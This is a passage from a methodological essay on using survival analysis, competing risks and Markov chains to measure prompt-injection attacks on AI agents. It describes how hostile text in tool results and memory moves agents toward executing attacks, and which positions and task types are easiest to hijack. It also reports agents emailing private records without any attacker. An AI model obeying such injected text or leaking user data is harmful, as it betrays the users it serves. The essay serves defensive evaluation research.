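*P̂*(*s*, *t*) = *P̂*(*s* + 1) × *P̂*(*s* + 2) × … × *P̂*(*t*).

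The result estimates the probability of being in each state at step *t* for a run in any given state at step *s*. Gorfine and colleagues write each factor as *I* + d*Λ̂*(*u*), where d*Λ̂*(*u*) contains the estimated hazards, with diagonal entries that make each row sum to zero.

For example, 100 runs might have hostile text in the context. At the first step, the text persists in 20 runs and disappears in 10, which leaves 70. A token limit then cuts off 20 of these, so 50 are still at risk. At the second step, the text persists in 10 of the 50 and disappears in 5.

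| Method | Calculation | Persisted within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Count the censored runs as failed attacks | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Leave the censored runs out | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Aalen–Johansen | 0.20 + 0.70 × (10 / 50) | 34% |

The first method assumes that none of the censored attacks would have persisted. The second discards 20 runs in which the text is known not to have persisted at the first step. The third keeps those runs and assumes only that the censored runs would have continued like the 50 that remained. The hazards of 0.2 and 0.1 imply the same answer as the third method.

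*The Utility of Multistate Models* notes that the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for survival curves, is a special case of this one. Without censoring, the estimated probability of being in a state is the share of runs in it, as Gorfine and colleagues note. For the 200 runs above, the method would return 45/200, which the tester already has. The method becomes useful when runs end early or when timing matters, but only if the data include enough transitions of each kind. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* sets this condition for models with many transitions.

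### Comparing systems with regression

A tester who wants to know how the model, the task or the type of attack affects each move can use multinomial logistic regression, which handles outcomes with more than two categories. For a run in state *i* with characteristics *x*, it assumes that

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *p*ᵢᵢ) = *α*ᵢⱼ(*t*) + *β*ᵢⱼ · *x*.

The left side is the log odds of moving to *j* rather than staying in *i*. The term *α*ᵢⱼ(*t*) is a baseline that can vary by step, and *β*ᵢⱼ measures how the characteristics change the odds. The data need one row for each step of each run, with the states before and after the step and the characteristics. Putter and colleagues recommend a related layout for medical data, with one row for each move that a patient is at risk of making, so the three patients in their example have 12 rows in total.

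*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits the single-event version. It models the step at which an agent claims a reward and ends its episode, over at most 20 steps, with a separate baseline for each step. With only one way to leave the starting state, the multinomial model becomes an ordinary logistic regression.

When text can leave a stage in more than one way, the coefficients are easy to misread. Suppose model A has the step probabilities used above: 0.7 that the text stays, 0.2 that it persists and 0.1 that the program removes it. For model B, the odds of persisting relative to staying are twice as high, and the odds of removal relative to staying are the same. The three weights are then 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing by their total of 1.2 gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. The probability of removal is lower for model B (8%, compared with 10% for model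 A) even though the coefficient for removal is zero, because the three probabilities have to add up to 1. The eventual chance of persisting is 80% for model B, compared with 67% for model A.

Selection is a more serious problem. In the colon cancer trial, fluorouracil with levamisole cut the rate of recurrence by about 40%. But among patients whose cancer recurred, the treated patients died at a rate about 27% higher than the others. Gorfine and colleagues warn against concluding that the treatment did harm. The patients who relapsed despite treatment may have differed from those who relapsed without it.

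A filter for hostile text can produce the same pattern. Suppose a tester uses 100 clumsy injections and 100 subtle ones, and the agent obeys 10% of the clumsy ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Without a filter, 60 of the 200 (30%) succeed. A filter then blocks 90 of the clumsy injections and 20 of the subtle ones. The remaining 10 clumsy and 80 subtle injections reach the agent, which obeys 41 of the 90 (46%). The ASR over all 200 has fallen to 20.5%, but the agent now appears much easier to fool, although it hasn't changed. Including the type of injection in the regression would correct this, if the tester knew which injections were subtle.

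### The Markov assumption

The matrix calculations assume that the next move depends only on the present state (the Markov assumption). In the example of 200 runs, this means that once the second agent has read the hostile text, it has a 50% chance of executing the attack, regardless of how the text got into memory.

Wang's relay experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In six runs, GPT-4o-mini was the second agent and either DeepSeek or GPT-4o-mini was the memory writer. All six reached the "relayed" stage, but only the three with DeepSeek's text went on to execution. If the choice of memory writer had made no difference, there would have been a one-in-20 chance that the three successes all fell in the DeepSeek group. This is weak evidence, but Wang suggests that only GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the instruction, which would explain the difference.

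Suppose something similar happened in the 200 runs. Of the 90 that reached the second agent, 45 carried a word-for-word copy, and the agent executed 40 of them. The other 45 carried a paraphrase, and it executed 5. The overall rate is still 45 of 90, and the chain still reproduces the observed ASR of 22.5%. If an engineer then installed a memory writer that stored just as much hostile text but always paraphrased it, the chain would predict no change, but the second agent would execute only about 10 of the 90, and the ASR would fall to 5%.

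Gorfine and colleagues point out that the Aalen–Johansen estimates of how many cases are in each state at a given time remain valid even if the Markov assumption is violated, as long as censoring is unrelated to the process. A tester can therefore trust the overall curve for the system tested. The assumption matters when the tester combines the probabilities in a new way, for instance to predict the effect of a repair, or asks what happens to runs already in a later stage.

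Landmarking partly addresses the problem for later stages. The tester picks a step, keeps only the runs that are in the given stage at that step, and estimates from there. Because this discards data, *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* develops a version for models in which only some transitions depend on the past.

An agent's history can affect its later transitions in many ways. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that take effect after the attacker has gone, divides an agent's context into parts, including a long-term memory file and a list of scheduled tasks. Hostile text in the memory file can have no effect until the user asks about a related topic, while hostile text in the task list can trigger an action at the scheduled time without a request. Both would count as "persisted", but their chances of doing harm at the next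 step may be quite different.

### Richer states, longer histories and restarted clocks

The most direct remedy is to split the state. In an example from Putter and colleagues, breast cancer patients have had both a local recurrence and a distant metastasis, and their risk of death may depend on which came first. A separate state for each order can restore the Markov property. A tester could likewise split "relayed" into "relayed verbatim" and "relayed in paraphrase", or "persisted" into "persisted in memory" and "persisted as a scheduled task".

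But the number of states grows quickly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds its states from true-or-false statements, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Ten such statements allow up to 1,024 combinations, although many will be impossible. The paper then estimates the probability of each transition by counting how often it occurs. In one example, 31 of the 184 transitions out of the state with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen lead to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is about 17%. Estimates are much less reliable for states that the robot rarely enters.

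A second-order chain lets the next move depend on the previous state as well as the present one. This helps when runs can reach a stage by different routes, for example if hostile text can reach the second agent either through memory or directly from a tool. It would not help with the paraphrased instruction, because all 90 runs reached "relayed" from "persisted". With five transient states and two absorbing ones, a second-order chain also requires estimating about 150 free probabilities, compared with 5 × 6 = 30 for a first-order chain.

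The third remedy is a semi-Markov model, in which the hazard depends on the time since the run entered its current stage. An ordinary chain with fixed probabilities assumes that an attack that has spent ten steps in a stage is as likely to move at the next step as one that has just arrived. But in Wang's runs, DeepSeek sometimes finished its legitimate task before it carried out the attack, so the hazard was probably low at first and higher later. Putter and colleagues call the semi-Markov approach "clock reset", because the clock returns to zero on entry to each new state. In their "clock forward" approach, it keeps counting from the start.

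*From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) uses semi-Markov chains to predict how long software takes to run, and describes their waiting times as able to follow any distribution. In an ordinary discrete-time Markov chain, waiting times must follow a geometric distribution. If the average wait is four steps, the hazard, or the chance that a waiting attack moves, is 25% at every step. A quarter of attacks therefore move at the first step, and about a tenth are still waiting after eight. An AI model that always finished its task before moving would not fit this pattern, even if its average wait were also four steps.

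A restarted clock still counts steps, which may be a poor measure of how closely two events are connected. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) instead traces which earlier events supplied the inputs to each action and counts the links in the shortest path between two events. If an agent saves text at step 2 and reads it at step 40, the two events are 38 steps apart but may be separated by only a link or two. In the paper's tests, a gate that blocked sensitive actions within a few links of untrusted text stopped five attacks that a step-based gate missed, without blocking more legitimate actions. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.0625), but it suggests that a record of where the text came from could define better states than a longer count of steps.

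### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, from April 2026, offers the most complete procedure so far, called TraceToChain, for fitting an absorbing chain to agents' logs and checking the fit. The chain has two absorbing states, success and failure at the user's task. TraceToChain is about reliability, so a model of an attack would need different absorbing states.

TraceToChain derives its stages from the recorded steps of each run rather than from a list written in advance. It converts each step into numbers based on features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, using a standard score of how well separated the groups are to choose how many there should be. The resulting states have labels such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry". The software counts the moves between states and adjusts the counts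 slightly so that unobserved moves do not get a probability of zero.

It then applies two tests. The first asks whether a second-order chain would describe the data better. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter:

ΔAIC = −2(*ℓ*₂ − *ℓ*₁) + 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁).

Here *ℓ* is the log-likelihood (a measure of fit), *k* is the number of free parameters, and the subscripts give the order of the chain. If ΔAIC is positive, the first-order chain passes. The second test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, compares how long successful runs took with how long the chain predicts they should take. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

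A simulation shows that the timing test is not enough on its own. The researchers generated 15 sets of runs from a process that depended on the previous two states. For all 15, the timing test accepted the first-order chain and the AIC test rejected it. The combined procedure accepted the chain for all 30 sets that did come from a first-order process. A tester who checked only that a chain reproduced the timing of attacks could miss a dependence on history that would make its predictions about repairs unreliable.

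The main validation used seven sets of 400 simulated runs, each set modelled on a different agent framework, such as ReAct or AutoGPT. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of each set and used it to predict the share of runs in the other half that would succeed by each step, up to step 50. The largest error in each set had a median of 4.8 percentage points across the seven sets and a maximum of 5.3. All seven sets also passed the timing test.

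These results show that the software can recover a Markov chain when the data come from one. The simulated runs came from absorbing chains with some noise added, so they can't show whether real agents behave that way. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves raw logs from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two widely used agent benchmarks, for later work, because those logs first need stable definitions of each step's features.

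Security testers would face two further problems. An error of five percentage points may be tolerable when half of all runs succeed, but it would be too large to distinguish an ASR of 1% from one of 4%. Clusters based on tools and error codes describe what the agent is doing, which may reveal little about how far the hostile text has got. Canary-based stages would be a better starting point, and testers could then use the two tests to check whether those stages capture enough history.

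### Earlier intrusion models and the missing study

The mathematics is much older than AI agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* credits the fundamental matrix to Kemeny and Snell's *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), and cites a 1980 paper by Cheung that used Markov chains to model software reliability. In 1997, Jonsson and Olovsson reported experiments in which students tried to break into a real computer system. During the main phase of the attacks, the times between breaches roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard. In 2004, Madan and colleagues used a semi-Markov model for systems designed to keep working under attack, and calculated the average time until security failed. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) continues this work with models in which a defender chooses how to respond in each state.

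No published study appears to have fitted a full multi-state model with competing endings to attacks on AI systems, though several come close. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) estimates transitions between attack phases from 400 runs, but the AI systems are the attackers and the target is an ordinary vulnerable machine. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) studies attacks on agents and applies survival analysis to the number of strategies an attacker tries before the first jailbreak, but models only that single event, with no intermediate stages. *SafetyDrift* (2026) fits an absorbing chain to agents' movement between levels of risk, which are not stages of an attack. Narayan and colleagues specify attack stages for ChainWatch but do not estimate the transitions between them.

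A shortage of suitable data may be part of the reason. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 evaluations of agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. Only 26 released step-by-step records, in full or in part, and none released everything needed to estimate how three outcomes compete: completing the task, stopping safely and exceeding the agent's authority. The closest was a set of 840 runs that recorded both attempted and completed violations but had no category for an agent that chose to stop. The audit covers agents that exceed their authority, whether or not anyone is attacking them, and excludes single-turn jailbreak tests, so it could have missed a suitable dataset on attacks.

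Wang's logs record the stages this model needs, but a chain fitted to the 76 undefended two-agent runs would estimate the first transition probability at 19/76 and the next two at 1. To learn anything about the later transitions, a tester would need runs in which hostile text gets into memory but sometimes fails at a later stage.

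## When another ending comes first: competing risks

A multi-state model can send every failed attack to a single state called "stopped", but attacks stop for different reasons. An agent may read a hostile instruction and refuse it, or it may finish its task before opening the page that contains it. An agent that finishes early gives no evidence of how it would have treated the attack. Statisticians call this kind of ending a competing event because it makes the event of interest impossible. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a man with prostate cancer who dies of heart disease and so can no longer die of the cancer.

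### Endings that pre-empt an attack

For an attack on an agent, there are at least five:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Task finished | The agent gave its final answer before it met the hostile content |
| Content dropped | The program trimmed the content from the context, or a summary left it out |
| Refusal | The agent read the instruction and declined it |
| Block | A filter removed the content or stopped the harmful tool call |
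| Error | The agent or one of its tools failed, and the run ended |

A run that hits a step limit is censored and belongs in none of these rows, since the attack might still have succeeded.

Refusals and blocks are final only if the agent doesn't try again. A refusal can also come too late. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, has separate scoring categories for agents that refuse at once, agents that take at least one action and then refuse, and agents that try and fail.

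Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentS4D* how much a single success rate can leave out. They tried 328 hostile cases against each of 20 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and assigned each of the 6,560 runs to one of five categories.

| Category | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,461 | 68.0% |
| Safe, with an explicit defence | 356 | 5.4% |
| Safe, met the content, no explicit defence | 1,072 | 16.3% |
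| Safe, contact with the content unconfirmed | 543 | 8.3% |
| Inconclusive | 128 | 2.0% |

The ASR over all runs, 68.0%, is the share of tests that ended in unsafe behavior. Excluding the last two categories raises it to 75.75%, which Zhou and colleagues call the conditional ASR. This is roughly how often an agent behaved unsafely after encountering the hostile content.

Only 356 of the other 2,099 runs (17%) contain evidence that the agent recognised a risk and acted to avoid it, so it would be a mistake to treat all 2,099 as successful resistance. In 489 runs the agent bypassed the file, page or tool that carried the attack. In 97 of the 128 inconclusive runs, the agent's output failed to export.

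In the same data, the agent also completed the user's task in 4,344 of the 4,461 unsafe runs, so finishing the task doesn't always compete with the attack. An attack usually leaves the agent free to finish, but finishing ends the run and rules out any later attack. Medical statisticians call this a semi-competing risk. For example, someone diagnosed with prostate cancer can still die of heart disease, but death rules out a later diagnosis. Testers therefore need to record which event came first, because a yes-or-no field for task completion doesn't capture the order.

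### Cumulative incidence and the cost of ignoring it

Suppose an agent has hostile text in its context. At each step it has a 10% chance of carrying out the attack and a 30% chance of finishing its task. The 10% is the cause-specific hazard of attack:

*h*(*t*) = Pr(attack at step *t* | run still going just before step *t*).

Out of 10,000 runs, we would expect the following:

| Step | Runs still going | Attacks at this step | Tasks finished at this step | Attacks so far |
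|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 600 | 1,800 | 16.0% |
| 3 | 3,600 | 360 | 1,080 | 19.6% |
| 4 | 2,160 | 216 | 648 | 21.8% |
| 5 | 1,296 | 130 | 389 | 23.1% |

The last column is the cumulative incidence. To calculate it, multiply the hazard at each step by *S*(*t* − 1), the share of runs still going after the previous step, and add up the results:

*F*(*t*) = *h*(1)*S*(0) + *h*(2)*S*(1) + … + *h*(*t*)*S*(*t* − 1).

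After five steps this gives 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + 0.1296), or 23%.

A tester might instead treat the finished runs as censored and use the Kaplan–Meier method. The estimated chance of avoiding attack would then be 0.9 at each step, and the five-step risk would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The method assumes that finished runs would otherwise have kept facing the same 10% hazard. At the fifth step, it applies that hazard to 66% of the original runs, although only 13% are still going. The error grows with time, because the Kaplan–Meier figure approaches 100% while the cumulative incidence never exceeds 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) advises using cumulative incidence when there are competing risks, because the Kaplan–Meier estimate is biased upwards.

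The 41% instead estimates how often the attack would succeed within five steps if no task ever finished first. Young and colleagues call this the risk under elimination of competing events. In their framework, a competing event counts as censoring only if the analyst has chosen to estimate this hypothetical risk.

To estimate from ordinary runs how often attacks would advance if runs didn't finish first, the analyst has to assume that the finished runs would have faced the same hazard as similar runs that continued. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* warns that analysts can't test this independence assumption with the data. Security testers can assign longer tasks or require the agent to open the hostile page, whereas no medical trial can prevent patients from dying of other causes. The result would still apply only to the altered tasks, since an agent may behave differently when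 it has more work left to do.

### Why a higher hazard can mean fewer attacks

The cumulative incidence of attack depends on how quickly the agent finishes as well as on how it responds to hostile text. Here are three agents with constant hazards:

| Agent | Hazard of attack | Hazard of finishing | Attacked within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| C | 12% | 50% | 19% |

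Agents A and B respond to the hostile text in the same way, but B works more slowly, which gives the attack more chances. Agent C is the most likely to carry out the attack at any given step, but the least likely to have carried it out within five steps. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* describes the same effect in medical data, where a characteristic can raise the hazard of an event without making the event more probable.

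An operator who wants to know how many runs will end in an attack can use the last column. A developer training a model to resist hostile text needs the hazard of attack, because in the last column a change that only made the agent faster would look like better resistance.

Fine and Gray (1999), in *A proportional hazards model for the subdistribution of a competing risk*, introduced a third quantity because the cause-specific hazard doesn't translate directly into the probability of an event. Their subdistribution hazard is

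*λ*(*t*) = Pr(attack at step *t* | no attack before step *t*).

The subdistribution hazard is conditional only on there having been no attack so far, so runs that have finished safely stay in the risk set even though nothing more can happen to them. For agent A, the hazard at the second step is 600 attacks out of 9,000 runs without an attack so far, or 6.7%, and it falls to 1.7% by the fifth step. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* notes that Fine and Gray acknowledged that this risk set is unnatural. Its advantage is that multiplying the values of 1 − *λ* gives the share of runs with no attack, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the correct five-step incidence of 23%.

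The Fine–Gray regression model assumes that each characteristic of a run, such as the AI model or the type of task, multiplies the subdistribution hazard by a constant. The sign of its coefficient then shows whether the characteristic raises or lowers the cumulative incidence.

| Quantity | Runs in the denominator | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard | Those still going | How likely is an attack at this step if the agent is still working? |
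| Cumulative incidence | All that started | What share of runs will have been attacked successfully by this step? |
| Subdistribution hazard | All without an attack so far, including finished runs | Which characteristics go with a higher or lower cumulative incidence? |

Austin and colleagues suggest that cause-specific hazards may suit questions about causes and the Fine–Gray model questions about prognosis. Agents A and B, for example, have identical cause-specific hazards, but at the second step B's subdistribution hazard is 8.9%, compared with 6.7% for A. A Fine–Gray regression would therefore show a higher risk for B. This is correct as a forecast, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that B is easier to fool.

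Statistical Horizons, a company that runs statistics courses, argues in a post that the Fine–Gray method is not valid for causal inference and recommends cause-specific hazards instead. Young and colleagues are more cautious about both methods. They argue that even in a randomised trial, a difference in hazards generally can't be read as a causal effect, because treatment changes which patients are left at later times. They define causal effects by comparing risks, and suggest also reporting the effect on the competing event.

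Their extreme example is a drug that immediately kills every patient through heart disease. None of the patients can then die of prostate cancer, so the drug appears to protect against it. A filter that crashed the agent whenever it opened a web page would cut the ASR in the same way.

A milder version may have occurred in the trial they analyse. Of 125 patients on high-dose oestrogen, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of 127 on a placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. The oestrogen group had fewer cancer deaths, but 89 patients died in each group. These raw counts don't establish that oestrogen caused the other deaths, but someone who saw only the cancer deaths would have had no reason to consider the possibility. A test of a defence should likewise report the cumulative incidence of every ending, including tasks the agent abandoned.

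### Hostile text placed later in a task

An experiment from May 2026 shows how strongly early completion can affect an attack success rate (ASR). In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Mohammadreza Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a financial report, each with an intended sequence of three tools. Rashidi ran each task five times, putting hostile text in the result of a different tool call each time, from the first to the fifth.

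In one task, the user asked which meetings were scheduled that week. The agent obeyed the hostile text when it was in the calendar, the first tool in the sequence. When Rashidi moved the text to the contact list, the second tool, the agent read the calendar, answered the user and never opened the contact list.

| Position | Followed | Resisted | Never met | ASR | Followed, among runs that met the text |
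|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% (12 of 18) |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% (4 of 7) |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% (2 of 7) |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0% (0 of 4) |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0% (0 of 1) |

The ASR at each position is the share of runs that met the text multiplied by the share of those that followed it. At the second position, this is 0.35 × 0.57, or 20%.

Most of the fall from 60% to 20% came from runs that never met the text. If the agent had still followed the text in 67% of the runs that met it, the ASR at the second position would have been 23%. Seven runs met the text at each of the second and third positions, so the fall from 20% to 10% came from fewer of those runs following it. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.59 by Fisher's exact test). Even the larger difference between the first position (12 of 18) and the third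 (2 of 7) is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18).

The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are weaker evidence still. No task needed more than three tools, so the agent could reach those positions only by making extra calls. It did so in five of the 40 runs and resisted each time. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true follow rate extends to 43%. A task that needed five tools might give a very different result.

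Rashidi suggests that an agent may resist late instructions better because it has already read several harmless results that establish what the task is about. This is plausible, but an agent reads the text late only if it can't finish the task after a single call and chooses to continue. These runs are therefore a selected group, and may differ from the others in ways that also affect how the agent treats an attack.

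The successful attacks show this selection. Three of the four successes at the second position were in file tasks, where the agent usually had to find a document and then read it. Sending a report to someone is a short step from summarising it, as Rashidi points out, so these tasks may be unusually easy to hijack. Across the four file tasks, attacks succeeded in two tasks at the first position, three at the second and one at the third. These numbers are tiny, but they show no steady protective effect. Rashidi proposes filling the context with neutral results before the hostile text arrives, which would test the effect of earlier reading without depending on which runs happened to last longer.

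The categories are also approximate. Rashidi inferred contact with the hostile text from the number of tool calls, but an agent can call tools out of order, as happened in one calendar task. In five combinations of task and position, a software fault prevented the text from being delivered. "Resisted" covers agents that recognised the attack, ignored it as irrelevant, or partly complied without using the attacker's exact target.

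Based on these results, Rashidi recommends sanitising at least the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred. But that share depends on running 20 tests at every position, including two that the agent rarely reached. Attackers can choose where to put their text, and Rashidi acknowledges that someone targeting file tasks could use the second result instead.

The ASR is more reliable when the competing event is equally common in every condition. In another part of the study, Rashidi kept the text at the first position and varied its style. The agent encountered the text in 18 or 19 of the 20 runs with every style, while the ASR ranged from 25% to 75%. Almost all of that variation must have come from how the agent responded after reading the text, although with 20 runs per style, none of the differences from the original style was statistically significant.

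### Agents that stop before they are tested

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no attack at any position, but in some runs it could not have read the attack text because it called no tool. This happened in 9 of 20 runs at the first position. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not follow the attack.

Haiku called no tool in 9 of the 20 runs that contained no hostile text, so its not calling a tool in nine of the attacked runs was not a defence against the attack. In the calendar task, it answered the user's question about meetings without opening the calendar. Four of the nine runs involved deleting files or data, and in these Haiku declined the task, cited a lack of permission or recommended manual steps.

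Rashidi argues that Haiku's ASR would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if a deployment required it to use tools in every task. The runs in which Haiku did use tools are evidence against this. Haiku followed the text in none of those 11 runs, while GPT-4o-mini followed it in 12 of the 18 runs where it encountered it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). The 95% confidence interval for Haiku's follow rate extends to 26%. Haiku might do worse on the tasks where it avoided tools, but only a test that made it use them could show whether it does.

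Haiku rarely reached the later positions. It made more than one tool call in only 18 of its 120 runs, 20 of which had no hostile text. Its zeros at positions two to five therefore mostly reflect that it stopped early.

Rashidi also tested whether a limit on the number of turns affects the risk:

| Turn limit | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
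| 7 | 65% | 20% | 10% |

An overview figure in the paper gives 10% instead of 60% for the three-turn limit at the first position and describes that limit as blocking attacks. The results table, the text and the count of 12 successes all support 60%, so the overview figure is probably wrong.

The limit made so little difference because most runs ended on their own before they reached it. Rashidi concludes that a turn limit is not a security control in this setting, which is reasonable for tasks this short. But in a task that needs ten steps, a three-turn limit would keep the agent from reaching most of the places where hostile text could be.

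### A chain with no way to finish

Leaving out the competing event can make harm look inevitable. In *SafetyDrift* (March 2026), Dhodapkar and Pishori studied agents that cause harm without any attacker, for example by reading customer records and then emailing them to colleagues. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated tasks and assigned one of five risk levels to each step. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone.

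They then estimated the probability of moving between levels at each step:

| From / to | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Violated" is the only absorbing state, so the chain predicts that every run will eventually end there. But only 186 of the 357 runs (52%) did, and the chain has no state for runs that ended without a violation.

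The model predicts a violation with certainty because a run in its chain never stops until it reaches one. Dhodapkar and Pishori instead attribute the certainty to their rule that an agent's exposure to data and its use of powerful tools can never go down, but a run could obey that rule and still finish safely. With the probabilities in the table, a run that starts at "safe" would take about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, whereas the real runs lasted 8.3 steps on average.

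Adding a "task finished" state changes the prediction. Suppose that a run at the critical level has a 10% chance of finishing at each step, and otherwise moves as in the table. Its chance of violating at that step is then 0.9 × 0.07, or 6.3%, and its chance of ever violating is

0.063 / (0.063 + 0.10) = 39%.

If the same 10% chance of finishing applies at every level before a violation, a run that starts at "safe" has a 37% chance of eventually violating. With a 5% chance of finishing, that rises to 56%. These chances of finishing are invented, and a tester would need to estimate them separately for each level and type of task. But any chance of finishing brings the prediction below 100%.

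According to the paper, the certainty applies only to agents that run indefinitely without supervision. Since real agents complete their tasks and stop, the paper recommends looking at the probability of violation within the expected length of the task.

This is better than the eventual probability, but the chain still assumes that no run finishes within that period. It gives a run at the critical level about a 30% chance of violating within five steps. If the run also has a 10% chance of finishing at each step, that chance falls to about 23%. Like the Kaplan–Meier error, this overstatement arises because the transition probabilities come only from runs that were still going.

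Pooling different kinds of task produces another odd result, in which the mild level appears more dangerous than the critical level. Across all tasks, a run at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of violating within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level.

| Type of task | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
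| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

Mild states occur disproportionately in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. Critical states occur in all types of task, including technical ones. An administrator's agent can reach a critical state by reading passwords and running code, then finish without sending anything anywhere. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that higher risk levels do go with higher probabilities of violation within each type of task.

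The 100% rate for communication tasks may be too high. The labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used and how sensitive the files were, so an email could still be counted as a violation even if the agent removed the private details before sending it.

The chain also failed a chi-squared test of the Markov assumption (*p* < 0.001). A model that used only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simplest version because they considered the gains modest and wanted a fast calculation.

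Pooling different types of task could account for some of this dependence on the past. A run that has spent several steps at the critical level is more likely to be a technical task, and therefore less likely to violate at the next step, than one that has just arrived from a lower level. Fitting a separate chain for each type of task would remove that part of the dependence, but each chain would still need a state for runs that finish safely.

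## Steps, attempts and runs that end too soon: time and censoring

A hazard is a probability per unit of time, so it is defined only once the tester chooses how to measure time. Tests of AI systems measure time in at least four ways.

| Clock | One unit | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within a run | One action by the agent | How soon does an agent act on hostile text it has read? |
| Turns in a conversation | One message and its reply | Does a model give way under continued pressure? |
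| Attempts at one goal | One complete try | How many tries does an attacker need? |
| Time since entering a stage | Steps or minutes since the attack got there | How long do attacks stay in a stage before they move on? |

Suppose an attacker fails in two attempts of ten turns each, then succeeds on the fourth turn of a third. The attack's length can be counted as three attempts, 24 turns in total, or four turns in the successful conversation. A five-turn limit on conversations would not have prevented it, but locking the account after two failed attempts would have.

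*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) used the fourth clock in a study of 62 Meta employees who attacked practice machines with and without help from a language model. It plotted the share of attack phases that people completed within *t* minutes of starting them. The clock restarts with each phase, so 40 minutes spent on reconnaissance doesn't count toward the time for the next phase. But each session lasted only an hour, so a person who began a phase at minute 50 had ten minutes to finish it. If they didn't finish, dividing by all the phases started counts that phase as still incomplete at 20 or 30 minutes, even though the session ended before then.

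### The survival function and the Kaplan–Meier estimator

If *T* is the attempt on which an attack first succeeds, the survival function

*S*(*t*) = Pr(*T* > *t*)

is the probability that the system withstands the first *t* attempts. To do so it has to withstand each one in turn, so

*S*(*t*) = [1 − *h*(1)] × [1 − *h*(2)] × … × [1 − *h*(*t*)],

where *h*(*u*) is the hazard at attempt *u*.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator replaces each hazard with an observed fraction, *d*(*u*)/*n*(*u*). The numerator *d*(*u*) is the number of goals on which the attack first succeeds at attempt *u*, and *n*(*u*) is the number of goals in the risk set, those that the attacker has not yet achieved and is still trying. Suppose a tester has 100 goals and can make three attempts at half of them, chosen at random, but only one attempt at the rest.

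| Attempt | Goals at risk | First successes | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 64% |
| 3 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 56% |

After the first attempt, 80 goals remain, and the tester drops 40 of them. For those 40, the tester knows only that *T* is greater than 1. This is called right-censoring because the unknown part lies to the right on a time axis. The dropped goals count only in the first row, and the estimated chance of success within three attempts is 44%.

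When every goal gets the same number of attempts, the estimate is simply the share of goals that the attacker has not achieved.

### Why observation stopped

A limit fixed in advance, such as ten attempts or 50 steps, ends the curve at that point but does not bias it, because the limit cuts off every run there regardless of what was about to happen.

Other limits stop runs in a way that is related to the outcome. Statisticians call this informative censoring. Suppose a tester runs an agent on 100 short documents and 100 long ones, all containing hostile text. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of obeying the text in a short document and a 40% chance in a long one. After the first step, the long documents fill the model's context window, and the program stops all the remaining runs on long documents.

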